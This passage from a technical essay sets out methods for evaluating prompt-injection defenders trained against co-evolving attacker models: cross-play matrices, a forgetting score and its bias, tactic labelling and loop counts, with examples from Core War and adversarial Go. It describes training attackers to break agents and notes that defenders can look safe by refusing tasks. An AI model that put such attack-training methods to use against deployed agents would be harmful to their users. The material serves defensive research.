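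Paulus and colleagues report that training is significantly more stable when the models learn from text that the current weights didn't generate. Bullwinkel and colleagues say the AdvGame team found GRPO unstable when applied directly. But AdvGRPO trained stably with GRPO in every version of its ablation, including the one that switched between training the attacker and the defender at every step. In these papers, stability mostly means that rewards and helpfulness don't collapse during training, and a pair of models could meet that standard and still cycle.

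## Testing for forgetting and cycling

A defender can lose old defences while its rewards still look good, so a developer has to test for the loss directly. This requires copies of the attacker and defender saved throughout the run. It makes sense to start with the archived attackers, because training a new one takes far more compute.

### The cross-play matrix

The developer picks, for example, five attackers and five defenders saved at regular intervals during training, and runs every attacker against every defender with all weights frozen. The result is a cross-play matrix, a payoff table with its rows and columns in order of training. The developer should test every pair on the same tasks, and neither model should have trained on them. At 200 cases per cell, the 25 cells take 5,000 runs.

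Each row shows how one attacker performs against successive defenders, as in the heat maps for ARLAS. The ASR falls and stays low if the defender learns to resist that attacker and retains that resistance. A later rise in ASR means the defender has lost some of it.

Each cell also needs the safe completion rate and the share of episodes in which the agent reached an injection. Otherwise, a defender that gives up early looks safe. Zhang and colleagues published a matrix of six attackers and six defenders that counts only episodes in which the agent reached an injection. They don't report how many such episodes each cell contains, so readers can't calculate the noise, and they sort the models by success rate instead of training order. The matrix is more useful for measuring the attackers' strength. Against the untrained defender, attack success rose from 38.80% for an untrained attacker to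 49.55% after the attacker learned from examples and 65.65% after co-training.

A run that already includes past attackers can give an early warning of forgetting without extra computation. In the first third of *CoER*'s training log, past attackers beat the current defender 1.8 percentage points more often than the current attacker did. In the last third, they beat it 7.6 points less often than the current attacker did. Past attackers as a group were therefore not becoming more effective relative to the current one. But these figures average over a changing pool, so one old attacker could have become effective again unnoticed.

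### A score for forgetting

Write *a*ᵢⱼ for the ASR of attacker *i* against defender *j*, as before, and let *n* be the newest defender. The forgetting score for attacker *i* is

*F*ᵢ = *a*ᵢₙ − min *a*ᵢⱼ, with the minimum over all earlier defenders *j* < *n*.

The forgetting score is an old attacker's success rate against the current defender minus its lowest success rate against any earlier defender. Suppose an old attacker succeeds against five successive defenders in 60%, 10%, 35%, 12% and 38% of cases. The first defender has no score because there is no earlier defender to compare it with. The scores for the next four are −50, 25, 2 and 28 percentage points.

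| Newest defender | ASR of the old attacker | Lowest ASR so far | Forgetting score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | | |
| 2 | 10% | 60% | −50 points |
| 3 | 35% | 10% | 25 points |
| 4 | 12% | 10% | 2 points |
| 5 | 38% | 10% | 28 points |

The final score is 28 points. The final defender is still better than the original, so comparing only the start and end of training would show a 22-point improvement and miss the loss. If training had stopped at the fourth defender, the score would have been only 2 points, even though the defence had already failed and recovered. The score is therefore worth calculating at every saved checkpoint, and separately for each attacker, since an average can hide a bad result against one of them.

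A low ASR at some earlier point doesn't always mean that the defender resisted attacks well. If the second defender reached 10% by refusing most of its tasks, the later rise may only mean that the model started doing its tasks again. A developer can avoid this mistake by taking the minimum ASR only over defenders whose safe completion was above some fixed level.

The score also doesn't show why a defence weakened. In the earlier three-tactic cycle, B's ASR is 80% against dA, 10% against dB, 40% against dC and 80% when dA returns, which gives a score of 70 points. B's ASR rises there because the defender switches defences, not because a defence erodes through lack of practice.

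One way to separate the two causes is to train a copy of the newest defender briefly on the old attacker's injections and then measure the other rows again. If resistance to the old attacker returns and nothing else gets worse, the defender had forgotten, and replay should help. If another tactic starts to succeed, the two defences conflict, and replay alone will at best produce a compromise.

### Why the minimum exaggerates

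An ASR of 30% measured on 200 cases has a standard error of

√(0.3 × 0.7 / 200) = 0.032,

or about 3.2 percentage points. In the worked series, the cells behind the 28-point score have errors of 3.4 and 2.1 points, which combine to about 4. The score is seven times that, so chance is not a plausible explanation.

Smaller scores are harder to trust, because the lowest measured rate tends to be low partly by luck. Suppose an attacker's true ASR is 30% against the newest defender and all ten earlier ones, so the defender has forgotten nothing. The lowest of the ten measured rates will average about 25%, so the forgetting score will average 5 points. If the archive holds ten such attackers, the highest of their scores will typically be about 11 points.

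The remedy is to choose the defender with the lowest ASR on one half of the cases and measure on the other half. With 200 cases, the developer uses the first 100 to choose that defender, then measures its ASR and the newest defender's on the second 100. Luck in the first half no longer affects the score, so a defender that has forgotten nothing will score zero on average. The halves should contain different tasks, because repeated attempts at the same task tend to succeed or fail together.

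Splitting the cases reduces precision. With 100 cases per cell, the standard error of the difference is about 6.5 points if the results are independent. Swapping the halves, repeating the calculation and averaging the two scores reduces it to about 4.6. The method can also select the wrong defender. In the worked series, the fourth defender might do better than the second on the first half, which would lower the expected score from 28 points to 26. This error makes forgetting look smaller, which is safer than reporting forgetting that did not happen.

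A simpler option is to fix the baseline in advance, for instance by using the defender saved right after it trained against the attacker in question. Sood and colleagues did something similar, comparing results on each type of injection with those from just after the model had learned it. This avoids the bias that comes from selecting a baseline, but the score will miss any defence that peaked later.

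### Why a wavy curve proves nothing

ASR swings between 0.8 and 0.1 in the three-tactic cycle, but it could do the same if the attacker invented a new tactic every time and the defender kept every old defence. The cross-play matrix distinguishes the two cases. In the cycle, there is always an old attacker with an ASR of 0.8 against the newest defender, whereas every old attacker would have an ASR of about 0.1 against a defender that had kept its defences.

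A flat curve does not rule out cycling either. If the developer measured the ASR only after attacker updates, the cycle would appear as a steady 0.8.

Ordinary noise can also make ASR rise and fall during training. If the true ASR is 30%, two neighbouring batches of 128 episodes will differ by ten percentage points or more about one time in twelve. The tasks and opponents also keep changing during training, which is why Zhang and colleagues warn that their training curves reflect the pressure on each model and do not measure its strength.

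### Labelling tactics over time

To find cycling, a developer has to look at the attacker's tactics. Each saved attacker writes injections for the same 100 tasks, against the defender it faced at that point in training. A judge then labels each injection with a tactic from a fixed list. The judge should see the injections in random order and without dates, and people should check a sample of the labels.

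The developer can then count how often tactics return. A tactic might count as having returned if its share of the attacks exceeds 30%, drops below 5% and later exceeds 30% again. With 100 attacks per checkpoint, the standard error is 4.6 percentage points at 30% and 2.2 at 5%, so sampling noise alone will rarely move a tactic's share from one level to the other. A return suggests cycling only if the defender had learned to resist the tactic in the meantime and then became weak to it again, which the developer can check in the matrix.

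Maps that arrange attacks by meaning are quicker to make but harder to interpret. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* plots attacks on 1,000 starting requests at several stages of training. When only the attacker was learning, its attacks were widely scattered at first and later gathered into a few clusters, including one about disinformation campaigns. This is useful evidence that the attacks narrowed, but the clusters partly reflect topics, and an attacker could return to a topic with a new tactic or use one tactic on every topic. Zhang and colleagues likewise caution that their maps still reflect differences in vocabulary between task suites.

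They ran 5,250 episodes to compare attackers from different stages but kept full records of only 2,206, mostly episodes in which the attack succeeded or the task failed. One of their comparisons across checkpoints used 11 matched travel cases. A developer who plans to look for cycles should save every attack, including those that failed.

The attacker's tactics may also change for reasons unrelated to the defender. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* reports that a jailbreak attacker's loss of diversity tracked the size of its updates, and that halving the learning rate prevented it. A tactic can therefore disappear without the defender learning to stop it. A useful control is to train the attacker against a frozen defender with the same settings. If tactics come and go at the same rate in that run, the defender's learning isn't driving the changes.

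### Counting loops

The matrix can also show whether the saved models beat one another in a cycle. When all players have the same role, a cycle needs only three players, each beating the next. In prompt injection, attackers play only against defenders, so a cycle has to alternate between the two roles, like the sequence dA, B, dB, C, dC, A in the three-tactic example.

The number of loops depends on what "beats" means. If an attacker wins when the ASR is at least 50% and a defender wins when it is 15% or less, the example contains only that one loop. If the attacker wins above 30% and the defender wins below it, the same table contains five. Three of those involve two attackers and two defenders, and the other two involve all six models. A developer should fix the thresholds before looking at the results, and leave a gap between them so that close contests don't count.

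Loops in a table show only that the saved models could cycle. To conclude that training did cycle, we should also see that the loop follows the order in which the models appeared and that the tactic labels show earlier tactics returning.

*Digital Red Queen* (Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues, 2026) counted loops directly while varying how many past opponents were used in training. The experiments used Core War, a programming game in which short programs called warriors share a computer's memory and try to crash each other. In each round, a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, wrote and revised warriors, and an evolutionary search kept the ones that did best against earlier champions. A new warrior faced only the previous champion when the history length was one, and all the earlier champions when it was ten.

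The researchers made 96 runs at each history length, each starting from a different human-written warrior. Increasing the history length from one to ten cut the total number of three-warrior loops by 77%. This is direct evidence that past opponents can reduce cycling, based on many more runs than any of the prompt-injection experiments.

The count of loops is fairly rough because one warrior defeats another if its average score over 20 simulated one-on-one battles is higher, however small the margin. AlphaStar's developers counted one player as beating another only if it won at least 70% of their games. Three evenly matched players whose results are coin flips form a loop a quarter of the time, so ten such players, who make up 120 trios, would produce about 30 loops by chance. Kumar and colleagues report the percentage drop in loops without this baseline, so it's unclear how many of the remaining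 loops are due to chance.

In every setting, the search for a new warrior started from all the past champions, even when only the latest one served as an opponent. The experiment therefore tests the effect of keeping past champions as opponents, but not the effect of keeping them as starting material. Their availability may even have made loops more common with the short history, because an old champion that happened to beat the latest one could be reused. Warriors also became better on average against unfamiliar human-written programs at every history length, so a run can contain many loops and still make progress.

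Core War is very different from defending an agent that reads email. Both sides play the same role, and the warriors are short programs, not networks whose weights drift during training. The result supports using past opponents against cycling, but it provides little evidence about whether they would stop a language model from forgetting.

### Attacking the finished defender

Old attackers can reveal only the weaknesses that training has already found. *Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), a benchmark for agent security, describes fixed sets of attacks as a way to compare defenders on the same inputs, and adaptive evaluation as a way to learn what an attacker can discover by studying the defender. The last test is therefore to freeze the defender and train a new attacker against it.

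*CoER* tests the finished defender in two ways, neither of which uses an entirely new attacker. In the first, mentioned earlier, four retained attackers made a combined eight attempts per case. The table shows how the number of broken cases grew with the number of attempts, for the finished defender and for the one that started from the untrained model and copied the teachers under fixed attacks.

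| Attempts per case | Comparison defender | *CoER* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 178 (15.00%) | 3 (0.25%) |
| 2 | 219 (18.45%) | 15 (1.26%) |
| 4 | 253 (21.31%) | 37 (3.12%) |
| 8 | 273 (23.00%) | 59 (4.97%) |

*CoER* remains much safer than the comparison defender, but its advantage shrinks with more attempts. The comparison defender has failed in 59 times as many cases as *CoER* after one attempt, and in fewer than five times as many after eight. The last four attempts still succeeded in 22 new cases, so the total would probably have kept rising with more attempts.

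Eight independent attempts at 0.25% each would have broken only about 24 cases. To reach 59, the attempts must have succeeded at least 0.6% of the time on average, so the first was unusually weak. The main test attacker had one, three and four successes in three repeated runs, which suggests that the 12 cases added by the second attempt came from a different checkpoint. An average of at least 0.6% is also higher than any attacker's success rate in the cross-play matrix, where *CoER*'s worst result was 0.47%. The four attackers may include stronger checkpoints than the matrix does, or the settings may have differed. Zhang and colleagues have not yet identified the checkpoints.

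These attackers also belong to the family the defender had learned to resist. Paulus and colleagues note that their own defender's robustness to the attacker it trained with is to be expected.

The other test is to freeze the defender and keep training a co-trained attacker against it. The attacker's success rate started at 0.36%, peaked at 0.59% after 30 updates, and stayed between 0.19% and 0.35% from update 40 to update 70. The peak was seven successes, about three more than at the start, and it was the best of several checkpoints, so the curve is not clear evidence that the attacker learned anything.

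That could mean the defender has few weaknesses left, or that the attacker couldn't find them because its habits were familiar and it had so few successes to learn from. At a success rate of 0.4%, about 60% of batches of 128 episodes contain no successes. AgentLAB's outside attacker succeeded 14% of the time, which is a reason to doubt that 0.59% is close to the true limit.

A stronger version of this test would train an attacker from a different base model, starting against weaker defenders and moving to the final one as the attacker's success rate improved. It would also need a control that runs the same attacker, with the same budget, against a defender with a known weakness. If the attacker can't break that defender, its failure against the final defender is little evidence that the final defender is robust.

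### Nine rounds of attack and defence in Go

The clearest example of a defender that resists its old attackers but still loses to a new one comes from the game of Go. KataGo, a Go program, plays far better than any human, but researchers had found that a weak opponent could beat it by luring it into forming a ring of stones and then capturing the ring. They called this a cyclic attack because of the ring, and the name is unrelated to cycling between tactics.

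Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tried to remove the weakness through training. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo until it resisted the latest adversary, then trained the adversary until it could win again. The defender played 18% of its games against the frozen adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The researchers then built a cross-play matrix of all the adversaries and defenders.

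In the matrix, each defender usually beat all the earlier adversaries with a moderate amount of search before each move. All the games from earlier rounds had stayed in the training data, in effect giving the defender an archive of stored attacks. Tseng and colleagues hadn't planned this, but they consider it a likely reason the defences lasted.

They then trained a fresh adversary against the final defender. It started from an early version of the original adversary that didn't yet use the ring attack, and it had no access to the defenders from earlier rounds. With less than 5% of the compute used to train the final defender, it won 81% of games using another form of the ring attack. A human can easily see what the variants have in common, but training on earlier ones didn't reliably help the defender against new ones.

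The fresh adversary won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096. The last adversary from the nine rounds, which had more training, won 59% at 4,096 positions and 42% at 65,536. Anyone reporting a fresh-attacker result therefore needs to state how much computing each side used, both in training and in play. For an agent, the equivalent of search would be how long it may reason before each action.

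Tseng and colleagues also found that a failed attack can make a defender look more robust than it is. The adversaries from the fifth, sixth and eighth rounds did relatively badly against the defenders they had trained on, but the ninth adversary beat every defender in the series. The researchers concluded that the earlier adversaries had got stuck during training and that the defenders they faced were no more robust than the last one. An attacker that never gets above 0.59% could also be stuck, rather than facing a robust defender.

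One proposal is to measure robustness by the least compute needed to train an adversary that wins at a given rate. An experiment can only give an upper limit on this amount, because a better training method might need less. Still, a developer can compare two defenders by running the same attack method against each with the same compute budget and plotting how its success rate changes with compute.

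The win rates in Go don't predict success rates for prompt injection, because a Go program has to move, whereas an agent can stop when a page looks suspicious, though stopping leaves tasks unfinished. But the study shows that a new attack can be reliable and take little compute to find even when the matrix is full of low numbers and the defender has kept everything it learned.

### An experiment that would isolate the archive

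The published ablations changed several things at once, including the attacker's strength and how much training each model got. A cleaner experiment would compare four versions of the same co-training run.

| Version | A quarter of the defender's attacked episodes |
|---|---|
| No history | Current attacker |
| Checkpoints | Past attackers writing new injections |
| Texts | Stored injections from past attackers |
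| Both | Half past attackers, half stored injections |

The other three quarters would use the current attacker in every version. No version would include past defenders, because they might strengthen the attacker and make the comparison harder to interpret.

All the versions should get the same total compute, including the compute used to run past attackers and check stored texts. Replay uses less compute per episode, so the version with stored texts would have some left over for extra training. That advantage should count, but the developer should also compare the defenders after equal numbers of updates to see whether the benefit comes only from the extra training. The developer should choose which checkpoint to test using a rule fixed in advance.

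Each version needs several complete training runs. If results vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, five runs per version would give about an 80% chance of detecting a 4-point difference between two versions. Testing all four versions would take 20 runs, so the first attempt would have to use small models. Five runs per version would easily detect forgetting as large as in the worked series, but not the gap of about two points that Zhang and colleagues found.

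In live co-training, a defender that forgets less also pushes the attacker to improve, so the runs can't fully separate the two effects. To remove this feedback, the developer could save the sequence of attackers from one run and train new defenders against that same sequence, with and without older attackers mixed in. Because the saved attackers don't respond to the new defenders, the two sides can't cycle, and a difference in forgetting scores would come from the defender's training alone.

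The finished defenders would then face three groups of attackers:

- Saved attackers from all the runs, so that no defender meets only its own former opponents. These give the forgetting scores and the loops.
- A fresh attacker for each defender, built on an unrelated base model and trained with the same budget each time.
- Injections written by people, which none of the models had seen.

If the archive lowers the success of saved attackers but not of fresh ones, it preserves known defences without making the model more robust in general, as in Go. If stored texts work as well as checkpoints, developers could avoid running old models. If forgetting scores are near zero in the version without history, there was little forgetting for an archive to prevent, and testing the remedy would require longer training or a wider range of tactics.

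Every comparison should also include safe completion under attack and the share of clean tasks finished, both at each saved checkpoint and at the end. A defender can get an excellent forgetting score by becoming steadily more reluctant to act, because it still resists the old attacks. To avoid counting this as success, evaluators can decide beforehand how large a drop in the share of clean tasks finished is acceptable, for example two percentage points, and reject any version that exceeds it.
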